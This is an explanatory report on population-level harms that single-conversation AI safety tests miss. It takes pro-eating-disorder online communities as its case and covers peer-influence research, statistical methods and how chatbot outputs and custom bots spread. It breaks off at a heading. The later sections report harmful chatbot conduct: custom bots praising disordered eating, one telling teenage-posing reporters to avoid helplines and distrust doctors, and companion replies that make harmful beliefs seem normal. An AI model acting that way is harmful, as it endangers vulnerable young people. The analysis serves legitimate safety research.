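# Evaluating population-level harms that single-conversation AI safety tests cannot see

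## What single-conversation tests measure and what happens after the conversation

Safety tests of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly score the text a model produces in reply to a message or over a whole conversation. These single-conversation tests don't track what happens to the output afterwards. Some harms arise only later, when people post the output in a group, others copy it, and the group comes to treat it as normal. Population-level harm means worse outcomes across a group or society, including for people who never used the model. Research on online communities that encourage disordered eating, much of it older than today's chatbots, gives some idea of how such harm could spread.

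In an invented case, a woman asks a chatbot for a simple eating plan. It suggests ordinary meals at set times and advises her to see a doctor before any big change. She posts the plan, without that advice, in an online group where many members have a troubled relationship with food. Several members copy it and report how strictly they have kept to it. Others try to be stricter, and within a few weeks the regulars call it "the plan". A sixteen-year-old who has never used the chatbot joins the following month and takes up the stricter version because everyone there seems to follow it. A tester who read the original conversation would have passed it, and nothing in it would have justified failing it.

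### How a single-conversation test works

A single-conversation test needs prompts (the messages sent to the model), the model's replies, and a rule for scoring them. It produces a failure rate, which is the number of failed checks divided by the total number of checks. The scoring rule often comes from the developer's own policies. For instance, OpenAI (2025) forbids using its services to promote eating disorders, so a reply that promoted them would fail. Either a person or a language model can score the replies. When OpenAI tested GPT-5, other language models checked each output against company policy.

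*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a single-conversation test works. It covers ways chatbots can encourage intimacy or dependence, and its rules prohibit behaviour such as unsolicited flattery or claiming to have had human experiences. The researchers searched WildChat, a research collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for opening messages that tended to draw out the prohibited behaviour. The final set had 969 messages, of which 322 were in users' own words and 647 were rewritten versions. Each of 26 models replied once to each message. Another model then judged the replies against the rules that applied to each message, for a total of 3,147 checks per model.

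The best performer, xAI's Grok-4.7, failed 13.8% of the checks, or about 434 of them. The same replies broke at least one rule on 32.2% of the messages. Huang and colleagues picked messages likely to cause trouble, so neither number is the share of everyday conversations that go wrong. The test works well for comparing models on equal terms, and the ranking hardly changed when the researchers used a different judge.

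A common criticism of such tests is that one reply is too little evidence. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) objects that most of them test isolated prompts and replies and ignore who is asking and why. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) adds that a single turn cannot show how replies accumulate, or how a person's state worsens during a conversation. It simulates longer conversations instead, including some about anorexia. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) also simulated longer conversations, using five invented users. The trouble in these usually came from warm replies rather than hostile ones, because the warm replies mirrored the user's feelings so readily that they made harmful beliefs seem normal.

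Developers and benchmark builders have also moved toward multi-turn tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists single-turn and multi-turn tests of harmful requests and a separate evaluation on disordered eating. Huang and colleagues added 229 conversations of two to five turns, chosen because the first reply had no problems but a later one did.

Multi-turn tests are a real improvement, and they would catch a chatbot that moved over twenty messages from meal planning to encouraging an eating disorder. But they still test one user at a time, since "multi-turn" only means more rounds between the same two parties. The transcript of the invented case would look as harmless at fifty turns as at one, because what went wrong involved the group, the missing line about the doctor, and a girl who isn't in the log.

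### Three kinds of population-level harm

The term covers several processes that call for different evidence, and it helps to keep them apart from the start.

- Small effects can add up. Suppose that a slightly careless phrase about food leaves one reader in 10,000 worse off. Among ten million readers that is 1,000 people. In a study of 500 users it is most likely nobody. (The figures are invented; they show the arithmetic only.)
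- An effect can spill over to people who did not use the model. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, give the example of a user who trusts a model's biased judgment and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. The job applicant bears the harm and may never learn that a model had any part in it.
- A group's norms can change, meaning that members revise their idea of what is common or acceptable. The sixteen-year-old in the invented case responds to what she takes to be everyone's habit. She might do so without ever seeing the original post.

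These can occur together, largely regardless of intent. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the user intends to hurt someone, from unintended harm to the user and unintended harm to others. Nobody in the diet case intends harm, so tests that look for malicious requests are poorly suited to it.

A well-known example of a norm shift comes from television. *Social Dynamics of Online Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Lerman, Karnati and colleagues, 2023) cites research from Fiji, where one form of disordered eating was almost unknown before Western programmes arrived in 1995 and grew quickly afterwards. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in Fijian life during the same years as causes. But it does show why reviewing the content of a single programme could miss such an effect, since a reviewer could have watched every episode and found nothing that recommended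 the behaviour.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues proposed three layers of evaluation: what a model can produce, how people interact with it, and how it affects the wider systems around it, such as a society or an economy. They pointed out that an effect too small to detect in individual interactions can become clear across a whole system, and that studying one person with one model reveals little about effects at scale. When they surveyed the evaluations that existed in October 2023, most were in the first layer.

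### Pro-eating-disorder communities

Eating disorders are mental illnesses marked by distress about eating and body image. The best known are anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa and binge eating disorder. They usually begin in early adolescence and can be fatal, most often in the case of anorexia. In online pro-eating-disorder communities, members encourage disordered eating or treat it as a way of life, often while giving each other real emotional support. According to *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), pro-eating-disorder content began in dedicated communities that presented anorexia as a lifestyle and has since spread, in looser forms, through mainstream social media.

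Lerman and colleagues collected about 2.5 million Twitter posts from late 2022 and early 2023 on dieting, body image and eating disorders. The harmful posts they sorted by purpose fell into three groups. Some were meant to motivate, such as progress reports and "thinspiration", the members' word for images or text meant to inspire extreme thinness. Some shared information. Many were social, with newcomers introducing themselves, asking for mutual followers or looking for a partner to keep them company. About 17% of the accounts that posted harmful terms named the eating-disorder or self-harm community in their profiles, so membership had become part of how a fair number of people presented themselves.

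Most of the known participants are girls and young women. *Problematic internet use and its relationship with eating disorders* examined such content on several platforms and found that almost all the participants and creators were young women. *Lives on the Line* compared girls and women with and without a history of eating disorders. The two groups spent similar amounts of time online, but those with a history spent more of it on forums and blogs. This pattern partly reflects who researchers recruit. *The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content* (Khatwa, Rees and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 interview-based and similar studies of people aged 11 to 25 with experience of disordered eating, and found only one that clearly included young men. Boys and men also take part, but their numbers are uncertain.

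People value these communities mostly for company. In 11 of the 13 studies that Khatwa and colleagues reviewed, young people said they felt lonely, isolated or misunderstood offline and had found others online who did not judge them. "I think it's where I belonged," one said. *Social interactions in online eating disorder communities* notes that many people with eating disorders hide their symptoms out of shame or fear of stigma. An anonymous forum is easier for them to approach than a clinic. When Lerman and colleagues ran the posts through software that detects emotion in text, it detected joy more often than any other emotion in the harmful ones.

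The same message often gives support and does harm. A kind comment on someone's weight loss comforts her but also reinforces the illness. Some of the young people in the review compared themselves with other members and felt they were not ill enough to deserve help. Others said the groups had drawn them deeper in, and some took advice from the groups that they regarded as reducing harm. Labels are not much of a guide either. Griffiths and colleagues found pro-eating-disorder elements in half of 250 TikTok posts tagged as being about recovery. A moderator who deleted only the openly cruel posts would miss most of the harm, but deleting everything would take away some members' only company.

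### From a reply to a behaviour

The path from a model's reply to a change in someone's health has five links.

1. Generation: the model produces an output.
2. Resharing: a user posts the output where other people can see or reuse it. The user may also post the prompt that produced it, or a custom chatbot, which is a version of the model that a user has set up with standing instructions.
3. Amplification: more people see the item, through reposts, replies or the algorithms that rank what appears in a feed.
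4. Normalization: members of the group change their view of what is common or acceptable.
5. Behaviour: people act differently, for example in how they eat or whether they seek treatment.

A single-conversation test covers only generation. It uses a sample of prompts that the testers chose, so it estimates what a model would produce if someone asked, but does not record what people did ask. The word "normalize" can mislead because it has two meanings. When researchers find that a companion chatbot normalizes a harmful belief, they mean that its replies present the belief to one user as acceptable. In the chain above, normalization happens among people, and a reply can start it without endorsing anything.

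The chain can break at any step. A user may never post the reply, the post may get no response, or members may read the plan and think it foolish. The chain can also loop, since any member could ask a chatbot for a stricter version of "the plan" and post the result. Some population-level harm involves no group. If a careless phrase directly harms a few readers in every million, the path runs straight from generation to behaviour.

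Better scores at the first link still help, because a model that never produced openly harmful material would deprive these groups of one source of it. Output that deserves to pass the tests is a harder problem. Many people need an ordinary meal plan, and a chatbot that refused to discuss food would fail them while doing little for the girl in the example, who never asked it anything. Ordinary dieting talk is also close to the harmful kind. Lerman and colleagues mapped which hashtags appeared together and found the pro-eating-disorder cluster closely tied to everyday topics such as diet and weight loss. One participant in the studies that Khatwa and colleagues reviewed had arrived while "looking for healthier recipes".

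Pro-eating-disorder communities are a useful case because researchers were studying how members influence each other long before members could post chatbot answers. In 2012, *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* described what members shared. By 2021, there was enough research on teenage girls for *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females* to review it. That same year, *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss* (Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer, 2021) reported on 1,170 members of one forum over 15 months. People wrote the posts in these studies, so the findings bear on the later links of the chain without a model being involved.

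Lerman and colleagues cite estimates that the prevalence of eating disorders rose from 3.5% in 2000–2006 to 7.8% in 2013–2018. That increase came before chatbots were widely used, so a further increase now would not, on its own, implicate them. Investigators need to estimate what would have happened without the model, or with a different version of it.

The same caution applies to the communities themselves. Lerman and colleagues argue that these groups make disordered eating seem normal and may delay recovery, but state that they have no evidence that joining one causes an eating disorder or worsens an existing one. People who are already unwell may seek out others like themselves, so a group can appear to make people ill even if it doesn't.

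## What research on pro-eating-disorder communities shows about peer influence

Members of a pro-eating-disorder community tend to resemble each other. Peer influence, in which members copy what they see others do, could explain this, but so could three other processes. A study is evidence of influence only to the extent that it rules out the other three.

Members of pro-eating-disorder communities can resemble each other without peer influence because of homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect. Girls who already have a troubled relationship with food look for others like themselves, so they are alike when they join. Shared surroundings can also lead members to change in similar ways without copying each other. They may all attend a school where people comment on each other's bodies, or a ranking algorithm may show them all the same dieting videos.

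The last is a greater readiness to seek a diagnosis. When one girl gets treatment, her friends may recognise their own symptoms and see a doctor sooner, so diagnoses rise even though no more people are ill. This peer influence is usually helpful, but anyone who counts diagnoses can mistake it for the spread of illness.

All four can operate in the same group. Randomly assigning people to such a community would separate the four, but it would be unethical, and Feldhege and colleagues consider long-term trials of this kind unfeasible. Researchers have instead looked for settings in which people did not choose their peers, or have used statistics to adjust for that choice.

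### Classmates who did not choose each other

Finnish school classes come fairly close to random assignment, because a family's address largely determines which school a child attends and pupils do not choose their classmates. Alho, Gutvilig and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission of Mental Disorders in Adolescent Peer Networks*, used national registers to find which class 713,809 Finns born between 1985 and 1997 were in during ninth grade, which ends at about age 16. They then examined whether pupils whose classmates had a psychiatric diagnosis were more likely to receive one later.

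Of these pupils, 47,433 had already been diagnosed with a mental disorder and counted as diagnosed classmates. Alho and colleagues followed the other 666,376 for a median of 11.4 years. In that time, 7,333 people were diagnosed with an eating disorder.

The study reports hazard ratios. A hazard ratio divides the rate of new diagnoses among people not yet diagnosed in one group by the same rate in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Pupils with one classmate who had an eating disorder had a hazard ratio of 1.10 for developing one themselves, compared with pupils who had no such classmate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data well, ran from 1.02 to 1.19. For pupils with more than one such classmate, the ratio was 1.29, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.63. That interval is wide because only 75 of the 7,333 cases came from this group.

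These differences are small in absolute terms. Across the whole cohort, 89 per 100,000 people were diagnosed with an eating disorder each year, or about 10 per 1,000 pupils over 11.4 years. From that baseline, a ratio of 1.10 means about 11 per 1,000, and 1.29 means about 13.

Peer influence would make risk grow with the number of diagnosed classmates. The estimated risk does grow here, but the two confidence intervals overlap so much that the growth may be chance. Alho and colleagues also made the same comparison for other disorders and groupings of disorders, nine in all, and neither eating-disorder result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

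The study handles homophily better than the other alternative explanations, though not completely. Some schools use aptitude tests to select pupils for special classes, such as music or bilingual classes, which could bring together similar teenagers.

Shared surroundings are harder to exclude. Alho and colleagues adjusted for the parents' education, income and mental health and for conditions in the municipality, and they allowed each school its own baseline risk. For mood disorders, the extra risk in the first year was 32% in a model that adjusted only for sex and birth year. It fell to 24% when they allowed for differences between schools and to 22% when they added the characteristics of the area. Nearly a third of the raw association therefore reflected where the pupils lived and studied. A school-wide baseline cannot capture something peculiar to one class, such as a clique that bullies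 others about their weight. Alho and colleagues acknowledge that with ratios this small, they cannot rule out unmeasured differences.

The study is weakest at separating new illness from greater readiness to seek a diagnosis. For all the disorders combined, the extra risk was highest in the first year after ninth grade, at 9% with one diagnosed classmate and 18% with more than one. Diagnosis usually comes well after an illness begins, so Alho and colleagues doubt that many new illnesses could have started and been diagnosed so soon. They think it more likely that a classmate's diagnosis prompted pupils to get help for a disorder they already had.

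It isn't clear that this holds for eating disorders. The eating-disorder ratio didn't change significantly over the follow-up, and Alho and colleagues say social influence among teenagers is plausible for eating disorders. But there were few cases, so the study could easily have missed a real change over time.

In the University of Helsinki's *Mental disorders may spread in young people's social networks*, Christian Hakulinen, one of the study's researchers, said that mental disorders "can spread from one adolescent to another". Jussi Alho described the evidence more accurately when he told MDedge, a medical news service, that the associations were "not necessarily causal".

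The follow-up study *Risk of Mental Disorders in Adolescence Associated with Peers' Diagnoses* (Alho, Gutvilig and colleagues, July 2026) covered 604,819 Finns born between 1985 and 2000. It left out eating disorders, so it cannot confirm the ratios of 1.10 and 1.29, but it is relevant to the explanations for them. It compared four sets of peers: pupils in the same year of lower secondary school, pupils in the same year of upper secondary school, people of the same age within the same square kilometre, and people of the same age in the same postal code area.

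For mood, anxiety and similar disorders, Alho and colleagues compared the fifth of people whose peers had the most diagnoses with the fifth whose peers had the fewest. The hazard ratio was 1.05 for lower secondary school, 1.17 for upper secondary school, and 1.01 or 1.02 for neighbours. If local conditions explained most of the resemblance, neighbours should have resembled each other more. However, Finnish teenagers apply to upper secondary schools, so similar people have the most opportunity to end up together in the setting with the highest ratio. The researchers analysed academic and vocational schools separately to allow for this, but that removes only part of the problem.

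They also repeated the analysis counting only diagnoses peers received after age 15. The association became weaker, though it should have become stronger if symptoms spread directly, because these peers were the most likely to have had symptoms at the time. In the 2026 paper, Alho and colleagues take this as support for the idea that diagnosis becomes more acceptable among friends, but they add that the narrower count also leaves out symptoms that pupils saw in earlier years. Psychiatric News, in *School Peer Groups May Influence Teens' Risk for Psychiatric Disorders*, noted that the effects were modest and that unmeasured differences might still explain them.

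Classroom exposure is also weaker than exposure in a pro-eating-disorder community. Most Finnish pupils with an affected classmate had just one, who may have hidden the illness. The sixteen-year-old who joins the group in the diet example meets dozens of people who talk mostly about eating disorders. The effect on her could be much larger than 1.10, but the Finnish design cannot estimate it because she chose to join.

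### Weight change in one online community

Feldhege and colleagues studied a pro-eating-disorder community on Reddit from August 2017 until Reddit banned it in November 2018. Members could display their height, current weight and desired weight beside their username. Many updated these figures as they changed, and the researchers used the updates to calculate each person's current and desired body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. They then fitted a model that estimated the average weekly change in BMI while allowing each person to have a different starting level and rate of change.

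Members' current and desired BMI both fell, but current BMI fell about six times as fast. Even members who were already very underweight lost weight. Members who wrote more posts and comments per week lost weight faster, and the model predicted that the least active members would gain weight.

The link with activity looks like a dose-response pattern, and Feldhege and colleagues treat it as support for their interpretation. But worsening illness could also explain it, by leading a woman both to lose weight and to spend more time in the group. Activity had no detectable relationship with changes in desired BMI, although the researchers had predicted one. If the group influenced members mainly by changing their goals, the most active members should have lowered their desired BMI the most.

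Members' desired BMIs also converged over time, which fits peer influence better. Those who began with higher goals lowered them, while those who began with the lowest goals raised them. Feldhege and colleagues suggest that members were adjusting to each other's displayed goals or to the similar bodies in thinspiration images. If so, a group norm influenced members' goals and made some of them less extreme. Regression to the mean could also explain the convergence, because people whose first recorded value is unusually high or low tend to record something closer to average the next time, whether or not anyone influences them.

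The study has no comparison group, such as people with the same symptoms who never joined or members of an ordinary dieting forum, so it cannot establish that the community caused the weight loss. People may well join a pro-eating-disorder community just as they begin to lose weight. Their weight would then fall after they joined even if the community had no effect.

The other large problem is which members the analysis includes. Of the 5,372 people who displayed measurements, Feldhege and colleagues had to exclude 4,101, or 76%, because they had only one measurement and so no change to calculate. They dropped 13 more for implausible values. That leaves 1,258 people, but the analysis covers 1,170, and the paper does not explain the difference. Some of the excluded members may have left quickly, and others may have stayed without changing weight. In a group that admires weight loss, members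 who have lost weight have more reason to update the measurements they display than members who have gained it. This would make the average loss look larger than it was.

Many members were also followed for much less than 15 months. Half had less than eight weeks between their first and last updates, and the median number of updates was three.

The paper's title refers to "Detrimental Effects", and its discussion says that the results "strongly support" them, but the design cannot establish causation, as the paper's list of limitations acknowledges. Of the four explanations, the study addresses only readiness to seek a diagnosis, which it does by measuring weight rather than relying on doctors' records. It does show that many people in the community were in physical danger and getting worse, which is reason enough for a platform or a clinician to pay attention.

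### Instrumental variables

In *Estimating Determinants of Attrition in Eating Disorder Communities on Twitter*, Wang, Mentzakis and colleagues (2019) tried to use statistics to make up for the missing experiment on a related question, why people stop posting. They found Twitter users who mentioned an eating disorder in their profiles, collected their tweets up to February 2016, and checked in August 2017 whether they had posted since. For the 2,906 users who had written enough to analyse, software rated the emotional tone of each tweet from −4 to 4, and the average of these ratings was the user's emotion score.

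Users with more positive scores were more likely to have left Twitter, but this doesn't mean that feeling better made them leave. A hospital stay might change a woman's mood and also keep her off Twitter. The cause might also run the other way, with time on Twitter lowering people's mood.

Researchers can avoid such problems by using an instrumental variable, which changes the supposed cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose someone wants to know whether exercise improves sleep. A lottery for free gym memberships would be a good instrument, because winning leads people to exercise more and is unlikely to affect their sleep in any other way. If the winners sleep better than the losers, exercise is probably the reason.

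Wang and colleagues had no lottery. As their instrument they used the average emotion score of the accounts that each user followed. Let Y be 1 if a user stopped posting and 0 if not, X the user's own emotion score, and W a set of other measured traits, such as the number of followers. Everything else that affects leaving goes into u. The aim is to estimate β in this equation:

Y = βX + γW + u

Ordinary regression gives a wrong answer if X is correlated with u, which would happen if a hospital stay affected both mood and posting. With an instrument Z, the calculation has two stages.

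1. Predict X from Z and W. The prediction keeps only the part of a user's mood that goes along with the mood of the accounts she follows, after allowing for W.
2. Estimate the equation again with the predicted X in place of the real one. The coefficient on the predicted X is the new estimate of β.

Without the other traits, the result reduces to β = cov(Z, Y) / cov(Z, X), where Z is the instrument, X is mood, Y is leaving, and cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The formula divides the difference in leaving associated with the instrument by the associated difference in mood. As an invented example, suppose that users who follow accounts one point more cheerful are 0.2 points more cheerful themselves and 6 percentage points more likely to leave. The estimate would be 6 / 0.2, or 30 percentage points for each point of mood.

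The real estimate was 29 percentage points, compared with 4.4 from ordinary regression. An effect that large cannot apply to a typical user, because about 85% had stopped posting and adding 29 points would give a probability above 100%. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Even the direction of the effect can be read as causal only if two conditions hold. First, the instrument, which is the mood of the accounts a user follows, must be related to the user's own mood. It clearly was, with an F statistic (the usual measure of an instrument's strength) of 440, when researchers customarily ask for at least 10. Second, the mood of the followed accounts must have no connection with the user's leaving except through her own mood. With one instrument for one cause, researchers can't test this second condition statistically and have to argue for it.

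The argument is open to challenge because people choose whom to follow. A woman who is starting to recover might follow more cheerful accounts because they suit her better now, then stop posting a few months later because she no longer needs the group. The method would count her departure as an effect of mood, even though the cheerful accounts had no influence on her. Wang and colleagues cite homophily, the tendency of similar users to follow each other, as a reason to expect a strong instrument, but it also makes the second condition doubtful.

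The researchers did check other ways the condition could fail. Cheerful friends might leave, and the user might then leave out of loneliness, so they adjusted for how many of the followed accounts stayed active and for how long. They also repeated the analysis using only accounts that did not follow the user back, since her departure was unlikely to affect people who weren't following her. The estimate hardly changed, at 30 percentage points. This makes it less likely that users were affecting the accounts they followed. It doesn't address the case of the recovering woman, because she also chose which of these accounts to follow.

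### Who stays and who leaves

Wang and colleagues found that people with more positive emotions left sooner, so those who remained were not representative of everyone who had joined. This result matters a great deal even if their instrument fails. The remaining members would be unrepresentative whether mood caused people to leave or was only correlated with leaving.

Half the users stopped posting within six months of opening their accounts. Those who stayed used more hashtags that promoted thinness. Those who left had written more about their health problems and about supporting others, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of movement towards recovery. Among users still active in early 2016, those at the centre of the network kept posting longer than those at its edges.

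A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. A hundred people join a group, and after a year 50 are better and 50 are worse, so on balance the group has had no effect. But 40 of the people who got better have left, compared with only 10 of those who got worse. A researcher who studies the 50 remaining members finds that 40 of them, or 80%, got worse. The posts have also become more extreme on average, which looks like a shift in the group's norms but happened only because the people who wrote milder posts left.

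Members leaving the community can bias the Reddit study, because it includes only people who stayed long enough to post a second measurement. Any attempt to judge an AI model by watching a community has the same problem. If posts about "the plan" grow harsher in the months after a chatbot's release, the chatbot may have changed what members do, or recovering members may have left, as they would have done anyway. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to follow the same people over time, including after they leave.

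Wang and colleagues could see only that an account had stopped posting, which doesn't show that its owner had recovered. The owner might have opened another account, moved to another site, or kept reading without posting.

### Separate circles on Twitter

Studies of Twitter conversations show that members of these communities hear little from outsiders. *Social interactions in online eating disorder communities*, published a year earlier by the same four researchers, used the same collection of 241 million tweets. The researchers sorted users by the hashtags they posted into 5,708 pro-eating-disorder users and 461 who promoted recovery, then mapped their replies and mentions. On a scale where 0 is random mixing and 1 is complete separation, the two groups scored 0.88. Messages between the groups were more negative in tone than messages within a group.

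The study also tried to measure norms by which members received the most attention. People who wrote more about body image were closer to the centre of the network in the pro-eating-disorder group, but closer to the edges in the recovery group. A newcomer to the pro-eating-disorder group would therefore see writing about body image rewarded. The researchers caution that their data cannot identify causes, since attention might encourage people to write about their bodies, or the people most preoccupied with their bodies might attract more attention. They also had no clinical information about the members.

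Later work found a similar separation. Lerman and colleagues lacked data on who followed whom, so they compared how many followers each account had with how many accounts it followed. The ratio was close to 1 for people who named the eating-disorder community in their profiles and about 52 for people who mentioned diet. They took the ratio near 1 as weak evidence that members follow each other back. The ratio is a poor sign of this because someone can have a hundred followers and follow a hundred entirely different people.

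In *Characterizing Online Eating Disorder Communities with Large Language Models*, Chu, Karnati and colleagues (2024) mapped retweets among 557,000 users and found that most stayed within clusters of like-minded accounts. The eating-disorder clusters were more closed off than those about diet or weight-loss drugs. The roughly 22,000 users in one cluster attacked the eating-disorder community and wanted it gone, but had little contact with it. The map includes only retweets that matched the researchers' search terms, so a user who also shared music and football posts with people outside the group would look more isolated than they were.

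Chu and colleagues also trained a language model on each community's posts and had it write new posts on set topics. GPT-4 rated 70.5% of the posts in the eating-disorder community's style as harmful, compared with 39.5% to 49.2% for the other communities. An expert checked 200 of these ratings and found 69% correct, with GPT-4 tending to rate harmless posts as harmful. The difference between communities is probably real, but the percentages are unreliable.

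These four papers are less independent than they look. The two by Wang and colleagues use the same set of tweets, and Lerman and Chu, who worked together on the later paper, used nearly identical searches over the same six months. The pattern is also not universal. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) found that conversations on Reddit and TikTok leaned more towards recovery and mixed more with mainstream topics, which it attributes to moderation.

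Lerman, Chu and their co-authors compare what happens in these groups to radicalization. In their account, a person who feels worthless finds a group that gives her an identity and support, sees increasingly extreme material there, and begins to post it herself. This is plausible, but they did not track how anyone's beliefs or health changed, so they could not observe the process. Lerman's team and Chu's team both admit that they cannot show that joining makes anyone ill. Neither team could tell people with an eating disorder from people who were only talking about one.

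People who are already alike would form a closed circle even without influencing each other, so the network studies do not separate homophily from influence. They do show that members mostly see each other's posts, which gives any peer influence many opportunities to act and outside views little chance to correct it.

### Experiments on exposure

Some researchers have run short experiments that randomly assign people to view pro-eating-disorder material. Random assignment accounts for homophily and shared surroundings, which none of the studies above can do. According to Feldhege and colleagues, experiments and surveys link exposure to more dieting and greater body dissatisfaction, but it is unclear whether the effects last.

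If the experimental results are sound, they are the most direct evidence that the content can do harm. But the experiments leave out much of what a community does, because a participant who looks at a website alone has no regulars to impress and no one to report her progress to. She is probably also healthier than the typical member, since it would be hard to justify showing such material to someone who is ill. So experiments can show that a post affects a reader, but they don't test the effects of months of contact with other people, which is where the communities' distinctive danger lies, if they have one.

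These three kinds of evidence do not quite add up to a complete account. The Finnish registers suggest a small peer effect among people who did not choose each other, though better detection may explain part of it. The experiments suggest that the content affects individuals in the short term. The online studies show unwell people, some of them getting worse, who interact mostly with each other. It is reasonable to believe that peer influence contributes to disordered eating in these communities, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much.

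### Support and recovery

Influence can also help people. If a classmate's diagnosis leads a girl to see a doctor about an illness she has hidden, the register records one more case, but she is better off. A study that treats every additional diagnosis as harm would wrongly count her as harmed. It could make the same mistake about people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek treatment.

*Social interactions in online eating disorder communities* found that the recovery community on Twitter was much smaller than the pro-eating-disorder one but more closely knit. Recovery users had more than twice as many connections each and were about five times as likely to return a reply or mention. The community's true size is uncertain because the search method selected users who posted repeatedly about eating disorders. It probably missed many people in recovery, who tend to write about other things too.

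Members of the harmful groups also support each other. Chu and colleagues found more expressions of love in the eating-disorder community than in communities about diet or body image, along with more anger, fear and sadness. They interpret this as members comforting each other and having somewhere to vent. The eating-disorder community also expressed far less joy and optimism than the others. This qualifies the earlier finding that joy was the most common emotion in harmful posts, since joy may be common there but still less common than elsewhere.

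Feldhege and colleagues measured weight, desired weight and activity, but not loneliness or support. Their data therefore can't justify their judgment that, given the risks, benefits such as support and reduced loneliness "appear negligible". The young people in the studies that Khatwa and colleagues reviewed said the company of other members was important to them, and often described the harm too. Neither kind of evidence shows how the benefits and harms balance for a typical member, and the balance probably differs between someone who visits for a month and someone who stays for years.

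Wang and colleagues cite small pilot studies in which health lessons delivered through online communities reduced body dissatisfaction and disordered eating. Dropout usually counts as a failure in such programmes, but Wang and colleagues point out that it may be a sign of success when the programme runs inside a community that shares harmful material.

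## How model outputs are reshared, amplified and made normal in groups

Members of pro-eating-disorder communities can now post material from a language model alongside their own writing. They can share an output such as a meal plan or an image, the prompt that produced it, or a custom chatbot. These spread in different ways, and some show almost no sign that a model was involved.

### Outputs, prompts and custom chatbots

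Model outputs spread like any other post. Anyone can copy the text or take a screenshot, and the copy stays in circulation whatever happens to the model. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) gives examples of this with ordinary posts, such as screenshots of Instagram posts shared on Twitter and Facebook. Copies are also hard to trace to the original conversation. The developer may still have that conversation in its logs, but a screenshot rarely contains anything that identifies it, and an ordinary text search will miss words inside an image. Some chatbots let users create a link to the conversation, which is easier to trace and shows readers the full reply, including parts that a user might have left out of a screenshot.

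A prompt takes more effort to pass on, because the reader has to run it, but the reader gets a new output that can be fitted to their own details. In the invented diet case, members who copy "the plan" all get the same plan. If the woman had posted her request instead, each member could have asked for her own version, and a search for copies of the original would have found nothing. The developer would see more of this spread, since many users would be sending it similar messages. It could also change what the prompt produces by updating the model, which would not change a screenshot.

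A custom chatbot can reach many people from a single post. Its creator writes the instructions once, and everyone who opens it has a private conversation under those instructions. People may also find it without a post if the platform has a search function. The bot's public page usually shows who made it, how it opens a conversation and how many chats it has had, but outsiders can't read the chats. The platform can delete the bot, but the creator can make another.

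Researchers can describe how an item spreads with the sharing ratio, R, which is the average number of further posts that each post directly leads to. If R stays below 1, the item dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − R) posts, including the original. An R of 0.8 gives an average of five posts. If R stays above 1, the number of posts keeps growing until the group runs short of people willing to share the item.

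R works well for finished outputs but badly for custom chatbots. If someone announces a bot once and nobody reposts it, its R is 0, even if 10,000 people use it. R also doesn't count people who run a shared prompt and keep the result to themselves.

### What members have shared

In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined an eating-disorder forum with over 500,000 users. One member had posted a very restrictive meal plan from ChatGPT. In a thread for AI-made thinspiration, members uploaded images, recommended image generators to each other and invited others to "post your own results". One of them also shared the prompt keywords used to make an image.

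The Center was arguing for regulation and gave a handful of examples without saying how many of the forum's users took part. The examples show that the practice existed by mid-2023, but not that it was common. The models used are long out of date, though people can post a newer model's output just as easily.

Graphika's *Character Flaws*, from March 2025, describes communities that also build chatbots for each other. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, searched five chatbot platforms for harmful characters active at the end of January 2025 and studied public posts by their makers and users. Eating-disorder and self-harm communities, which existed long before these tools, were among the first to adopt them. Their members discussed the bots mostly on X and Tumblr, and most often in connection with Character.AI, a site where users create chatbots for others to talk to.

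Some of the bots played a friend who was also ill and praised the user for disordered eating. Others played a harsh coach who insulted the user. Members posted screenshots of their conversations, along with instructions that let people with no technical skill build their own bots. Graphika thinks the bots probably meet a social need for members who feel alone.

Graphika also found practices that could make chatbots more extreme over time. Some creators polled other users on what to build next, took requests, or used saved conversations to design new bots, so that one bot's output helped shape another. However, most of these examples come from groups that make sexual characters, and Graphika's report doesn't show that eating-disorder communities do the same.

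In November 2024 the news site Futurism found several of these bots on Character.AI with simple keyword searches, including one with more than 13,900 chats. Its reporters had given their age as 16. Character.AI's rules already banned content that glorified eating disorders, but the company removed only some of the bots that Futurism flagged. The bots' descriptions were also unreliable. One bot described as offering comfort to people with eating disorders told the reporters not to call a helpline and said doctors knew nothing about the subject.

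Kendrin Sonneville, a professor of nutrition science at the University of Michigan, told Futurism that people who look for such bots are "probably already at high risk". That makes the bots more worrying, but also makes their effects harder to measure, because many of their users would have been unwell without them. Sonneville added that researchers had so far done little research on the effects of this material in chatbot form.

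Erin McAweeney, Graphika's director of intelligence, told Teen Vogue that searches for eating-disorder and self-harm terms also turned up chatbots that supported people and discouraged harmful behaviour. She said the company had been "really focused on harms" for its report, so the report can't show what share of such bots were harmful.

AI-made images may also be spreading beyond these communities. SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026) describes a BBC interview with Mia Perumal, a 19-year-old student who has recovered from an eating disorder. Perumal said she had seen more and more very thin AI-generated people in her social media feeds over the past year, with comments from girls as young as 12 asking how to get the same body. This would be amplification in the ordinary sense, since the girls did not have to join a community to see the images. But this is one person's account,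 and a ranking algorithm may show her more of this material than most people see.

### Character.AI

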